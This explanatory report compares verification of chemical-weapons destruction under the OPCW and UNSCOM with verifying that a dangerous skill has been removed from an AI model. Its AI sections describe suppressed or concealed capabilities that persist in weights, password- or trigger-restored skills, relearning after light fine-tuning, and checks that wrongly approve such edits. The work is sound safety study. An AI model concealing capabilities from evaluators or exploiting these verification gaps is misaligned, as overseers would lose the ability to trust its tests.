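# Verifying that a dangerous capability has been destroyed rather than hidden

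## What has to be shown before a capability counts as destroyed

In May 2026, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) found dozens of chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, at several sites in Syria. Syria had declared neither the munitions nor the sites. The chemicals that Syria declared and gave up had left the country twelve years earlier, and other states had destroyed all of them, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

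When an owner reports that a dangerous capability is gone, someone else has to decide whether it has been destroyed or only hidden. Arms inspectors have long done this for chemical weapons. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar demand when they state that a model can no longer help someone build such a weapon, and researchers still disagree about what would prove it. "Capability" here means what a state's programme or an AI system can do when someone competent tries to make it do so, whether or not it does so by default.

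### The treaty's standard

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, set up the OPCW in The Hague. Under the treaty's terms, set out in the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, each member agrees never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, and must destroy the weapons it has and the plants that made them. Within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for it, a new member must declare the location, quantity and detailed inventory of its weapons, any transfers since 1946, its production plants, and the laboratories and test sites it used mainly for weapons development.

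Part IV(A) of the treaty's Verification Annex defines destruction by its result. The process has to convert the chemicals, in an "essentially irreversible" way, into a form unsuitable for making chemical weapons, and it has to make munitions and devices permanently unusable. A state may choose its own method, but it may not dump the weapons in water, bury them on land or burn them in open pits. Burial doesn't meet the definition because it puts a drum out of sight but may not change its contents much. In August 2025, the OPCW sampled deteriorated barrels buried in Syrian soil, and the analysis still showed a chemical warfare agent.

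The word "essentially" is a concession that no conversion is strictly final, since a chemist with a plant and the right ingredients can make a nerve agent again. A sensible reading is that the residue must give nobody a useful head start. One can look for a head start in an AI model too, even though there is no physical material to inspect.

Verifiers have to show that the owner's declaration is complete, as well as that everything on it has been destroyed. A declaration is accurate if what it lists is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Under the annex, on-site inspection of declared weapons is meant to confirm the "accuracy" of declarations. Inspectors go to the listed depots, identify the chemicals, count the munitions and attach seals so that they can tell if anyone removes stock. Even if done perfectly, these checks would not reveal a depot missing from the list. In Syria the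 OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 declared production plants, but in May 2026 it still could not regard the declaration as "accurate and complete". Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW had information indicating that more than 100 others may have been involved in the chemical weapons programme.

Completeness also depends on what the rules require an owner to list. The CWC lets a state leave out weapons that it buried on its own territory before 1977 and that remain buried, and weapons dumped at sea before 1985, so a declaration can be legally complete even if old shells remain in the ground. A state must also report, secure and destroy any weapons it discovers after its first declaration. By August 2026, inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 of the newly found Syrian bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era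 Chemical Weapons* (2026). Even a willing government may never be able to list everything. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, acknowledged in Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* that he does not believe a "100-percent accurate declaration" will be possible.

### Why an AI capability cannot be counted

The AI models at issue are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. In training, the network processes a very large body of examples, and when it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The finished model is a file of these numbers. A model with eight billion weights, small by current standards, takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Fine-tuning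 is further training of a finished model on a small amount of chosen data. It can add a skill, change how the model responds, or restore something that an earlier edit removed. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download ("open-weight" models), while others keep the file on their own servers and let people use the model only through a website or a programming interface.

A model's skills come from training and are spread over its weights in ways that researchers can only partly read, so there is no line of code to delete to remove one. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) tested four methods for locating the weights or internal features behind a particular piece of knowledge. Each one either did no better than an untargeted edit or gave an inconclusive result.

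An inspector can count shells and weigh chemical agent, but testers can observe a model's capability only by giving it a task, and the model's performance varies with how they set the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between a system's results on tests before release and what it does in use. A low score may therefore mean that the model lacks the capability or that the test failed to elicit it.

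### Removal, suppression, refusal and restricted access

Suppose a developer wants a model to lose one harmless fact, that the capital of Canada is Ottawa. The lightest measure is to leave the model unchanged and add a filter that blocks questions about Canadian cities. This is restricted access, and anyone who has the model file can run it without the filter. The developer could instead train the model to refuse the question or to answer "Toronto". Both are forms of suppression, because they stop the model from showing a capability that its weights still hold. Removal would leave nothing in the weights that makes the fact easier to regain.

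Proud and Fram used this question. They trained two copies of an open-weight model to refuse questions about geography, and both copies refused all 159 held-out test questions. The researchers then had a weaker model propose answers, such as Toronto, Vancouver and Ottawa, and asked the refusing models whether each one was correct, yes or no. When the right answer was among the candidates, the refusing models picked it 90.8% of the time on average, compared with 96.2% for the original model. This is strong evidence that the weights still held much of the knowledge, even though the method would have been of little use to an attacker. Over all 159 questions, it did slightly worse than taking the weaker model's most common answer.

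*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defines removal precisely, by comparing the edited model with one retrained without the data to be forgotten. The full training set is D, and the part to be forgotten is F. Training a new model from scratch on D without F involves chance, so it yields a probability distribution over possible models. Unlearning is exact if the edited model follows the same distribution, and approximate if the distance between the two distributions, on some stated measure, is no greater than a tolerance τ. The edited model's score on a quiz about Canada matters to this definition only as one way of comparing it with the retrained model.

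Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for removing the influence of specific training data, and they argue that most safety work falls outside that definition. Nobody can list the exact documents that taught a model to help with a bomb, and it is a policy decision whether harmful help includes only step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry around them. Even a model retrained without the listed documents might infer the dangerous part from the rest of its training data, so a developer could remove the documents' influence perfectly and leave the capability intact. A clean baseline for verification is therefore a model that lacks the capability but is otherwise similar to the edited one.

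*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) reports a small laboratory version of this comparison. Kaleem trained two small language models on most of a set of invented facts, the birth cities of 156 fictional people. He trained other copies without a chosen group of these facts. In a third set of copies, he suppressed the same group by editing only the upper layers, so the lower layers provably still held the facts. Asking the models for the birth cities barely distinguished the suppressed models from the never-taught ones, with scores between 0.51 and 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Tests that examined the model's internals or measured how fast it relearned the facts scored between 0.65 and 1.00.

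The comparison also shows that a lower score is not always better. The never-taught version of the smaller model gave the true city a typical probability of about one in 8,000. The unlearned versions put it below one in a trillion, although a model with no information about a person has no basis for ranking that person's birthplace so low. Part of the drop was general damage, since unlearning also lowered the probabilities for people no model had been taught about, but part was specific to the unlearned facts. Kaleem's models are tiny and a birth city is much simpler than a skill, but the result is enough to rule out a plain question-and-answer test as proof of removal.

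Other papers use a looser standard. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes concealed capabilities, which a prompt, password or trigger can bring back without changing the weights, from erased ones, which none of these can bring back. It accepts that light fine-tuning can restore some of what it counts as erased. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, uses a three-step scale, from suppressed behaviour through weakened knowledge to "true forgetting", which it equates with a model trained from scratch without the material. The looser standard may be enough if the only concern is outsiders questioning the model through a website, but it is too loose if the concern includes someone stealing the weights or the developer itself, since either could fine-tune the model.

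### Three places where a capability can survive

A claim of destruction can be false because the capability survives in the item the owner says it has destroyed. A chemical agent may be only partly neutralised, or a shell may be drained but left fit to refill. Similarly, an AI model's weights may still hold a skill after an edit meant to remove it. In another of their experiments, Proud and Fram weakened a model's ability to write programs in Perl, and in five runs they did so without much harm to its other skills. All five edited models regained at least half of what they had lost after training on eight examples.

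The capability can also survive in another item that nobody declared. For a state, this could be a hidden depot, as in Syria. For a developer, it could be a copy of the weights from before the edit, such as a backup, a copy on a partner's servers or a stolen copy. It could also be a related model that has the same skill and was never edited. Editing the declared model, however thoroughly, does not affect any of these. If the developer had already published the original weights, the claim of destruction fails because nobody can recall them.

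Finally, the means to rebuild may remain. The CWC partly addresses this by requiring members to destroy production plants as well as weapons. But its definition of a production plant excludes any facility that can make less than one tonne a year, and while states must declare their weapons laboratories, the general duty to destroy covers only weapons and production plants. No treaty can erase what people remember. In AI, the means to rebuild are training data, code, computing power and skilled staff. Nothing done to a model's weights can be final because, as Proud and Fram point out, an attacker with enough computing power can train a new model from scratch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that this costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system. So the question is how long rebuilding would take, what it would cost and whether anyone would notice.

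It is harder to tell whether a skill survived or was rebuilt in an AI model than it is with a shell. The eight Perl examples might have uncovered the old skill or taught a new one. Training a comparable model that had never learned Perl can show which happened. If that model needed thousands of examples to reach the same level, the edited model's weights must have retained part of the skill. If it also needed only eight, the edited model had no head start, and the problem would be that Perl is easy to teach.

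### Two errors, and who pays for them

A verifier can accept a false claim or reject a true one. Accepting a false claim mostly harms people who had no part in the decision. Syria illustrates the danger to people when weapons outlast a declaration, although the OPCW never accepted Syria's declaration as complete. In 2020, long after the declared chemicals were gone, the OPCW's Executive Council was still demanding that Syria declare the facilities behind the chemical weapons used in attacks on three days in March 2017. With an AI model, the people at risk are those who might be harmed by its misuse, while the developer has a product to sell.

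Rejecting a true claim harms the owner. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports that the treaty's members suspended several of Syria's rights and privileges in April 2021 and restored its voting rights only in July 2026. Syria's declaration was incomplete, but a state that told the whole truth and was not believed could face the same penalty, and it would have no hidden weapons to hand over to end it. A developer whose true claim is rejected has paid for the removal and has probably lost some useful performance along with the dangerous skill, but gets no credit for either. Its customers lose a safe product, and other developers have less reason to attempt removal.

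For weapons that could kill thousands, most people would rather a verifier reject too many claims of removal than too few. Several developers were similarly cautious in 2025, when they added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. But a verifier who rejects every claim provides no information, and a stricter threshold does not fix a test that measures the wrong thing. Kaleem examined a rule that approves an edit if the model's internal activity has shifted at least 1.5 times as much on the facts the edit was meant to remove as on unrelated ones. The rule rejected an erasure that provably removes everything a linear detector could read, and it approved one of the models whose lower layers still held the facts. Changing the threshold could not correct both errors, because reducing one kind increases the other.

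### Where the comparison is weak

The largest difference between a nerve agent and a model is that the model can be easily copied. To make a second tonne of agent, a state needs ingredients, a plant and workers, and if it hides an existing tonne, that tonne is missing from the depot. A 16-gigabyte model file can be copied in minutes at almost no cost, and the original stays in place, so an auditor would find nothing missing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of a model as spreading "internationally and irreversibly" once its weights are released. Copying does help inspectors in one way, because testers can attack as many copies of an edited model as they like, whereas incinerated agent cannot be examined again.

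The other serious difficulty is that a dangerous capability can also have legitimate uses. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, contrast sarin, which has no civilian use, with a cluster of AI chips that can train both medical models and cyberweapons. The contrast is slightly overstated, because chemical inspectors also deal with substances such as chlorine that have ordinary uses. The CWC defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, so a toxic chemical is exempt if its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds it in types and quantities consistent with that use. Inspectors can check the quantity of a chemical, but a model's knowledge of chemical reactions has no comparable quantity, and the same knowledge can be used to design a drug or a poison.

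Skills are also hard to separate. Proud and Fram tried ten times to remove a model's Perl ability by editing every layer, checking as they went for harm to its ability in Bash, another programming language. In eight of the ten attempts, the model got worse at Bash before its Perl ability had fallen to the target. A developer asked to remove a dangerous skill may therefore have to give up harmless related ones, which is another reason to settle for suppression.

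The comparison works better for the means of rebuilding. AI chips, like nuclear material, are physical, countable and made by few suppliers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a suggestion that the OPCW's control of precursors, the ingredients of chemical agents, is a strong analogy for controlling computing power, but warns that each such analogy has significant limits. One limit is how quickly AI changes. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the CWC's procedures of 1997 still largely work because chemical weapons have hardly changed, while AI capabilities turn over every 6 to 24 months. Another limit is staffing. They estimate that an international inspector earns $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI developer earns $500,000 to $3 million.

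## Watching and sampling a declared stockpile as it is destroyed

A claim of destruction is easiest to check when the owner lists its weapons, lets inspectors count them, and destroys them while the inspectors watch. Eight states have done this under the CWC, with a combined stock of about 72,300 tonnes. The rules are in Part IV(A) of the treaty's Verification Annex, which sets out what owners must do and what inspectors may do, but mostly doesn't explain which kind of cheating each measure would stop.

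Suppose a state owns 10,000 artillery shells, each holding 3 kilograms of the nerve agent sarin. It wants to appear to destroy all of them while keeping the sarin from 100.

### From the declaration to the plant gate

The state first submits a declaration giving each depot's name, its coordinates and a site diagram showing the bunkers. The declaration also gives the total weight of each chemical and, for each type of munition, the calibre, the number of items and the nominal weight of chemical in each one. These figures have to agree. Ten thousand shells at 3 kilograms each hold 30 tonnes, so if the state reported 29.7 tonnes to keep back 300 kilograms, it would have to explain the gap.

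Other rules prevent the state from relabelling its chemicals. It must report a mixture under its most toxic ingredient, so it can't dilute sarin with a solvent and report it as solvent. For binary weapons, which keep two components apart until use, the state must report how much finished agent the key component would produce if all of it were converted.

Once the state has declared the weapons, it may move them out of the depot only to destroy them. It may continue ordinary maintenance, which the OPCW monitors, but may not replace the chemical or the shell bodies. Without this rule, the state could replace good sarin with spoiled sarin during supposed repairs and later destroy the spoiled batch in front of witnesses.

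Inspectors then check the inventory against the shells. They normally remove the seals they attached during the count once it is finished, so the stock needs other protection in the months or years before destruction. Instruments at the depot provide part of it, and repeat visits provide the rest. The OPCW schedules these visits so that the state cannot predict them, and announces each one 48 hours ahead. On each visit the inspectors may count everything, or only the buildings or weapon types they choose, and they may look inside any container. Removing shells between visits is therefore risky, because the state doesn't know which bunker the inspectors will ask to see.

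Inspectors may also tag any shell they want sampled. Each tag is unique and shows if someone has tried to remove or alter it. The tagged shell must be sampled before destruction operations end, either at the depot or at the destruction plant. The tag stops the state from substituting a different shell when the sample is taken.

The plant itself could be built to cheat, for example with a pipe that carries agent past the reactor to a hidden tank. The annex therefore requires checks before the plant starts work. The state hands over piping and instrument drawings, flow rates, temperatures and pressures, the designed destruction efficiency, and a description of what comes out and where it goes. The Technical Secretariat, the OPCW's permanent staff, gives the state a draft inspection plan at least 270 days before the start, and inspectors make a first visit at least 240 days before. The Executive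 Council, which has 41 member states, should finish reviewing the plan at least 180 days before the start, and any Council member can object. In the last 60 days, inspectors install and test their equipment and carry out a final engineering review. A bypass would stay hidden only if the owner left it off the drawings and the inspectors missed it on site.

Weapons could also be diverted on the way from the depot to the plant. At least four hours before each shipment leaves, the state must give the inspection team leader written notice of the depot, the departure and arrival times, the types and quantities of weapons, the method of transport and whether any tagged items are on board. Inspectors at the plant count each shipment when it arrives. If a truck leaves with 200 shells and arrives with 190, the written records will show the shortfall within the day.

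### Inside the plant

During destruction, the annex gives inspectors the right to verify seven things. The right-hand column below lists the most obvious cheating each check would expose.

| What inspectors may verify | What the owner might otherwise do |
|---|---|
| Receipt of weapons at the plant | Deliver fewer shells than left the depot |
| The temporary holding area, and the types and quantities in it | Remove shells between delivery and destruction |
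| The type and quantity being destroyed | Feed in dummies, or count some shells twice |
| The process of destruction | Drain agent into another tank, or stop the reaction early |
| The end-product | Report agent as destroyed while some is still intact |
| The mutilation of metal parts | Keep drained shells for refilling |
| The integrity of the process and of the whole plant | Use a pipe, door or machine that is not in the agreed drawings |

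Inspectors check these things by continuous monitoring, meaning that they or their instruments are present throughout an operation. An occasional visit would show only that the plant worked properly that day. Instruments can record flows and temperatures all night, and inspectors can notice things that no instrument measures, such as a new door.

Continuous presence takes a lot of labour. In 2023, 31 inspections at three American destruction plants took 2,572 inspector-days, or about 83 each, according to the OPCW's annual report (2024). By comparison, 128 inspections of ordinary chemical factories, which handle none of the chemicals on the treaty's control lists, took 1,142 inspector-days, or about nine each. Instruments can replace some of this labour. In the OPCW's *Verification* (2015), an expert group recommended adding remote monitoring equipment, such as cameras that transmit their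 data, to the approved list. Such equipment had proved useful at hard-to-reach sites in Syria.

The annex also requires the state to submit a detailed plan before each year of destruction and to report the actual amounts within 60 days of the year's end. At the end of an active phase, inspectors count what has left the depot and what remains. If the invented state has destroyed 4,000 shells, 6,000 should be left. The Secretariat then confirms the state's report for that period, so small discrepancies come to light after a year instead of building up until the end of the programme. This is a simple form of material balance, an account in which everything made or acquired must equal what was used, destroyed, lost and left. The CWC's version, however, starts from the declared stock rather than everything the state ever made.

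The host state keeps some influence over these checks. Inspectors choose which items to examine, but under a verification plan that the state has agreed to. They also use data from the plant's routine operations where it is good enough, with "appropriate data authentication". Readings from the owner's flow meter are weaker evidence than readings from one the inspectors installed, and their value depends largely on how well inspectors can tell whether anyone has altered them.

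### One plant at work: Blue Grass, Kentucky

The United States built its last two large destruction plants at Pueblo, Colorado, and at the Blue Grass Army Depot in Kentucky. The munitions to be destroyed at Blue Grass included M55 rockets filled with sarin. An M55 is awkward to take apart because it contains a nerve agent, an explosive charge and a solid-fuel motor, all inside a tube used for both shipping and firing.

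The plant separated the motor from the part that held the agent. It treated the drained agent with a hot caustic solution, which breaks down the sarin and leaves a watery waste called hydrolysate. Inspectors then followed the pieces to different sites. The OPCW records that in 2023 the Secretariat verified the destruction of Blue Grass hydrolysate at a commercial waste plant in Port Arthur, Texas. It also verified the destruction of rocket motors at Anniston Army Depot, Alabama, in a static detonation chamber, a sealed and heated vessel in which explosive parts burn or blow up. Three more motors, still attached to the end caps of their tubes, went to Redstone Arsenal, also in Alabama.

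If inspectors had stopped checking at the plant's exit, they would have confirmed that rockets went in and liquid came out. The treaty requires destruction to be essentially irreversible, and that depends partly on what happens to the liquid next.

The annual report also shows how the agreed plan constrained the operator. When the United States wanted to separate rockets in an earth-covered storage building during 2023, it had to submit an addendum to the plant's description, a set of diagrams, and amendments to the facility agreement and the verification plan.

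Pueblo finished destroying its stockpile on 22 June 2023, and Blue Grass destroyed its last rocket on 7 July. After the United States declared the storage depots at both sites empty, inspectors made four inspections, found no chemical weapons and ended routine monitoring of the depots. Work on the leftover rocket parts at Blue Grass continued under verification after the last rocket was destroyed.

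### Finding out what is in a shell

A shell full of water looks much like a shell full of sarin. Inspectors can establish by counting and watching that 10,000 shells went into the plant, but they need a chemical test to establish what was in them. They also need to test the waste chemically to check that no agent remains.

An OPCW laboratory poster from about 2014 describes how inspectors take samples. They usually collect 2.5 millilitres of a liquid that may be a pure warfare agent, and dilute it where they collect it. They divide a sample into eight portions: one for the inspected state, two for analysis on site and five held in reserve for laboratories elsewhere. The state can repeat the analysis on its own portion, so it would have trouble claiming later that the inspectors had contaminated the sample.

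The main instrument combines gas chromatography with mass spectrometry. The chromatograph vaporises the sample, and a stream of gas carries it through a long, narrow tube with a coated inner wall. Some compounds cling to the coating more than others, so they come out at different times. Each compound then enters the mass spectrometer, which breaks its molecules into electrically charged fragments and sorts these by mass. The pattern of fragments is nearly unique to each compound. Inspectors compare this pattern and the time the compound took to emerge with a reference database, which held data on more than 5,000 compounds at the time of the poster.

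The method usually detects compounds at about one part per million, or one gram of agent in a tonne of waste. Faster, cruder tools can help when the question is simple. At Marchwood, a British military port, inspectors used Raman spectroscopy to check the identity of waste from the *Cape Ray*, an American ship that had neutralised Syrian chemicals at sea. The technique identifies a substance by how it scatters laser light.

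The OPCW's poster describes false positives as a major challenge, because an impurity that looks like a banned chemical could lead to a false accusation against a state. A false negative can occur if the chemical is missing from the database. This gap would matter much more in a search for an undeclared agent than at a destruction plant, where the owner has already named the chemical and inspectors only need to check whether the name is right.

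Commercial secrecy similarly limits what inspectors can detect. Some companies fear that a full analysis would reveal their products or processes, so they require inspectors to run the instrument in a restricted mode. Inspectors then compare the sample with the OPCW's reference data, but not with the large commercial libraries that would identify its other ingredients. They can find out whether a listed chemical is present without learning the factory's recipe, but they can't fully describe the sample, and a new poison that was on no list would probably go unreported.

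If the inspectors need outside confirmation, the OPCW sends portions of a sample to at least two independent laboratories. It had 30 designated laboratories in November 2023, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. By the end of that year, 26 were approved for environmental samples such as soil and liquids, and 19 for biomedical samples such as blood, with many approved for both. The designated laboratories include some in the United States, Russia, China and Iran. If laboratories in rival countries separately reached the same result, a state would find it hard to dismiss that result as a political invention.

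Laboratories must take part in annual proficiency tests to keep their status. They analyse samples whose contents the organisers know. In October 2023, the OPCW arranged for an Indian institute to prepare the samples for the 54th test and a Dutch one to evaluate the results. The tests don't fully reproduce real conditions. Laboratories supporting the UN's 2013 investigation of chemical attacks in Syria faced many more samples than in a test and heavy pressure to report quickly, according to the expert group behind the OPCW's 2015 report. The group wanted tests to cover a wider range of chemicals and concentrations.

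### How many shells to open

Opening shells filled with nerve agent is slow and dangerous, so inspectors will test only some of them. Part IV(A) sets no sample size, but inspectors can calculate one using standard sampling theory.

Let N be the number of shells, D the number of fakes among them, and n the number that inspectors draw at random. The first shell is genuine with probability (N − D)/N. If it is, N − 1 shells remain and N − D − 1 of them are genuine, so the second is genuine with probability (N − D − 1)/(N − 1). Multiplying n of these fractions together gives the chance that every shell in the sample is genuine and the inspectors miss the fraud:

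P(miss) = C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If two of ten shells are fake and inspectors draw three, the chance that they miss both fakes is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or about 47%.

If a state has drained 100 of its 10,000 shells and refilled them with water, inspectors need to test about 294 shells for a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. If it has faked only ten, they need to test about 2,590, more than a quarter of the stock. If it has faked only one, they need to test 9,500.

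If the sample is a small share of the stock, the number of draws needed (n) is roughly 3N/D, where N is the size of the stock and D is the number of fakes. The sample size therefore depends almost entirely on the proportion of fakes. If one shell in a hundred is fake, about 300 draws are enough for a stock of 10,000 or of a million. For ten fakes in a stock of 10,000, the formula gives 3,000 draws, which is more than needed because each genuine shell that inspectors set aside makes the fakes a larger share of what is left.

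A verifier has to decide in advance how much missing agent would matter. A sample of 294 is designed to detect the loss of 300 kilograms of sarin, but it would miss the loss of 30 kilograms about three times in four. That is still a dangerous amount, so it makes sense for the CWC to combine sampling with a full count and continuous monitoring.

The 95% means that if there were 100 fakes, inspectors who sampled 294 shells would find at least one of them 95 times in 100. A stockpile that passes is not necessarily 95% certain to be genuine, because that also depends on how likely the state was to cheat. The calculation also assumes that the chemical analysis recognises every fake. If it recognised only nine in ten, the inspectors would need to sample about 330 shells.

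The most fragile assumption is that every shell has the same chance of selection. Suppose the 10,000 shells are in 50 bunkers of 200 each and all 100 fakes are in one bunker. If inspectors draw 400 shells at random from the whole depot, they have about a 98% chance of finding a fake. If they save time by picking two bunkers at random and testing all 400 shells in them, the chance falls to 4%, because they have in effect made only two draws.

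The problem is worse if the owner chooses which shells the inspectors can sample. A depot commander might bring 1,000 shells to a shed and invite the inspectors to pick any 294. Their draw would be random, but the commander would have kept any fakes out of the shed. In the formula, D would be zero, and the inspectors would find nothing however many shells they opened. So it matters that the annex lets inspectors pick the items themselves, enter every part of the depot and tag what they choose.

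None of these rights helps find shells that the state never declared. If it had made 10,500 and hidden 500 of them in a tunnel, a larger sample would not reveal the hidden ones, because N in the formula is the number the state declared.

### What inspectors verified, and how long it took

Eight states declared chemical weapons stockpiles: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, Syria, the United States and one that asked the OPCW not to name it. The Russian and American stocks made up more than nine tenths of the total. *Chemical Weapons Challenges Ahead* (van Ham, van der Meer and Ellahi, 2017) puts the Russian stock at 40,000 tonnes and the American at 28,000.

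By the end of 2023, the OPCW had accounted for all 72,304 tonnes of declared chemicals. About 60% by weight was nerve agent, mainly sarin, soman, VX and a Russian agent related to VX. Another 17,440 tonnes was sulfur mustard, which blisters the skin and lungs. The inventory lists almost four tonnes as "Unknown". The OPCW also verified the destruction of 417,833 declared empty munitions and other pieces of equipment.

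The figure of 100% needs small qualifications. It includes 2.9 tonnes of the most tightly controlled chemicals that owners withdrew for permitted purposes, such as research, instead of destroying them. It excludes the chemical weapons remnants that Iraq declared, and it excludes old shells and weapons abandoned abroad, which the treaty treats separately. China, for instance, had declared 115,741 items that Japan left on Chinese territory, of which 88,155 had been destroyed by the end of 2023.

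Fourteen states declared 97 production facilities between them. They destroyed 74 and converted the other 23 to peaceful use. The OPCW still monitors some of the converted facilities.

*Destruction*, from India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC), reports 2,053 inspections at 46 destruction facilities. They took 236,150 inspector-days, a little over three for each tonne of chemical.

Destruction ran far behind the treaty's timetable. For the most dangerous category of weapons, the annex required an original member to destroy 1% within three years of the treaty's entry into force, 20% within five, 45% within seven and everything within ten (April 2007). States could ask for more time, but no more than 15 years in total (April 2012). Russia and the United States missed the final date.

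Uzumcu (2024), who became the OPCW's Director-General in 2010, recalled in a speech that the treaty offered no legal way to extend the deadline again. After "lengthy and sometimes fierce debates", the member states let the major owners continue if they accepted extra transparency measures. Russia finished in September 2017 with help from American and other foreign programmes, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Celebrating a milestone* (2017). The United States finished in July 2023, more than eleven years after the final deadline but ahead of a later commitment to finish by 30 September 2023, which Israel National News reported. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, reported that the whole American effort took more than 30 years.

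The delays in destruction give no reason to doubt the final count, though they meant more years in which the owners still held usable weapons and inspectors had to keep visiting depots. If anything, it is reassuring that both countries admitted they were late, because an owner that cared only about appearances could have declared a smaller stock and finished on time.

Safety was one reason for the slow pace. *In the Post Destruction Era, a Continuous Need for the OPCW* (Arias, 2024) states that destroying the agents proved harder and more expensive than making them, because people and the environment had to be protected. The crude methods that the treaty bans would have been much cheaper. Under the treaty, the owner pays for destruction and normally also for verification, which is the smaller expense. In 2023 the OPCW spent about €30 million of its total spending of about €72 million on verification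 and inspections worldwide, including inspections of ordinary chemical factories.

### What the inspectors could not have seen

The OPCW (2023) announced on 7 July 2023 that it had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile. This claim doesn't cover states outside the treaty, which had declared nothing. Jakob's *Chemical weapon control and disarmament* lists four such states at the end of 2023: Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan.

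It also limits what the announcement can establish about the treaty's own members. To steal 100 shells from a watched depot, the state with 10,000 shells would have to get past the inventory, the surprise visits, the shipment notices, the arrival count and the chemical tests, and one slip would expose it. It could avoid all of these checks by leaving the same 100 shells off the declaration. A cheat therefore has more reason to hide weapons before the procedure begins when the procedure works better on declared ones.

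Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, gave his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023) four days after the last American rocket was destroyed. He celebrated the irreversible destruction of 72,304 tonnes "under stringent verification", but also said that Syria's declaration still could not be considered accurate and complete. Both statements were correct, because the only Syrian material in that total was the 1,300 tonnes Syria had declared.

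## Checking a destruction that nobody witnessed: Iraq and South Africa

The OPCW can check the destruction of a declared stockpile because its inspectors arrive while the weapons still exist. In Iraq, inspectors had to assess destruction that had already happened, relying on the word of a government that had lied to them.

On 3 April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 687, which gave Iraq 15 days to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The resolution also required that these weapons be destroyed under international supervision. The Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to supervise this, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN system's nuclear inspectorate, handled the nuclear programme. Iraq could not sell its oil freely until it had verifiably disarmed.

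### The secret destruction of 1991

Iraq declared some of its weapons and hid the rest, because its leaders expected the inspections to be weak and brief. According to an UNSCOM briefing reproduced by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008), Iraq declared 48 operational missiles and kept 85, and declared 30 "special" warheads (meant for chemical or biological agents) and kept 45. It kept all of its biological weapons and declared none of them.

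The plan changed after a confrontation in late June 1991. Iraqi guards blocked an IAEA team at two sites and fired warning shots, but the team left with photographs and video showing that Iraq was hiding uranium enrichment equipment. Iraqi leaders feared another war. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, reported that a senior official then ordered Mahmud Faraj Bilal, a former deputy head of the chemical programme, to destroy all the hidden chemical and biological munitions within 48 hours (CIA, 2004). When Bilal replied that this was impossible, the official told him to use the air force and the missile force. Over the following weeks, Iraqi crews blew weapons up, melted them down and poured chemicals onto the ground.

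In March 1992, Iraq admitted that it had destroyed missiles and chemical munitions, but it still concealed its biological weapons. In a November 1997 letter to the Security Council, it described the destruction as "entirely unrecorded", because it had not expected to have to prove it. This was not quite true, since Iraq had given UNSCOM an inventory of the destroyed missiles two years earlier.

### Counting engines in the desert

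Reconstruction worked best for missiles. Iraq had imported 819 of the banned type, and UNSCOM found no evidence of more than one supplier. The supplier handed over its delivery data, including engine serial numbers, so the starting total didn't depend on Iraq's word. According to UNSCOM's last full report, circulated in the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), Iraq fired 516 in its war with Iran and 93 in the Gulf War, and used up 77 in training and tests. UNSCOM watched the destruction of another 48, and Iraq claimed to have destroyed the remaining 85 on its own.

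In 1996 and 1997, inspectors dug up the remains of those missiles and sent them for laboratory analysis, which identified engines from 83 of the 85. UNSCOM's members said they were satisfied that they had effectively accounted for 817 of the 819. Engines were useful to count because each missile had one, and enough of it survived an explosion to be recognised. But the Iraqi inventory also mentioned seven Iraqi-built missiles, described as training models. Inspectors found no trace of these and had no supplier to ask about them.

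UNSCOM used aerial photographs to check the dates Iraq gave for destroying its weapons. Iraq produced a document stating that 15 special warheads had reached a site called Nibai on the evening of 8 July 1991 and that crews destroyed them there the next day. A photograph of the site taken on 9 July showed no warheads and no destruction. Photographs also contradicted Iraq's claim to have destroyed missile launchers at another site in July, and Iraq then changed the date to October. Iraq had coached its staff for interviews about the launchers until August 1997. UNSCOM also found that Iraq had planted, moved and removed pieces of weapons at some destruction sites. Inspectors therefore could not accept testimony or fragments without checking them against other evidence.

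### The chemical balance

UNSCOM drew up a material balance for chemical weapons, but had to start it in January 1991 because inspectors could not fully verify Iraq's figures for earlier years. Iraq declared that it had held more than 200,000 special munitions over the life of the programme and had used or disposed of about 100,000 by 1988. The table gives the balance from UNSCOM's *Status of the Verification of Iraq's Chemical Weapons Programme*. It covers filled and empty munitions, including some biological ones.

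| Iraq's account of munitions held in January 1991 | Number declared | What UNSCOM could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Left after the Gulf War | 56,281 | 40,048 destroyed under supervision; about 16,260 accounted for in other ways |
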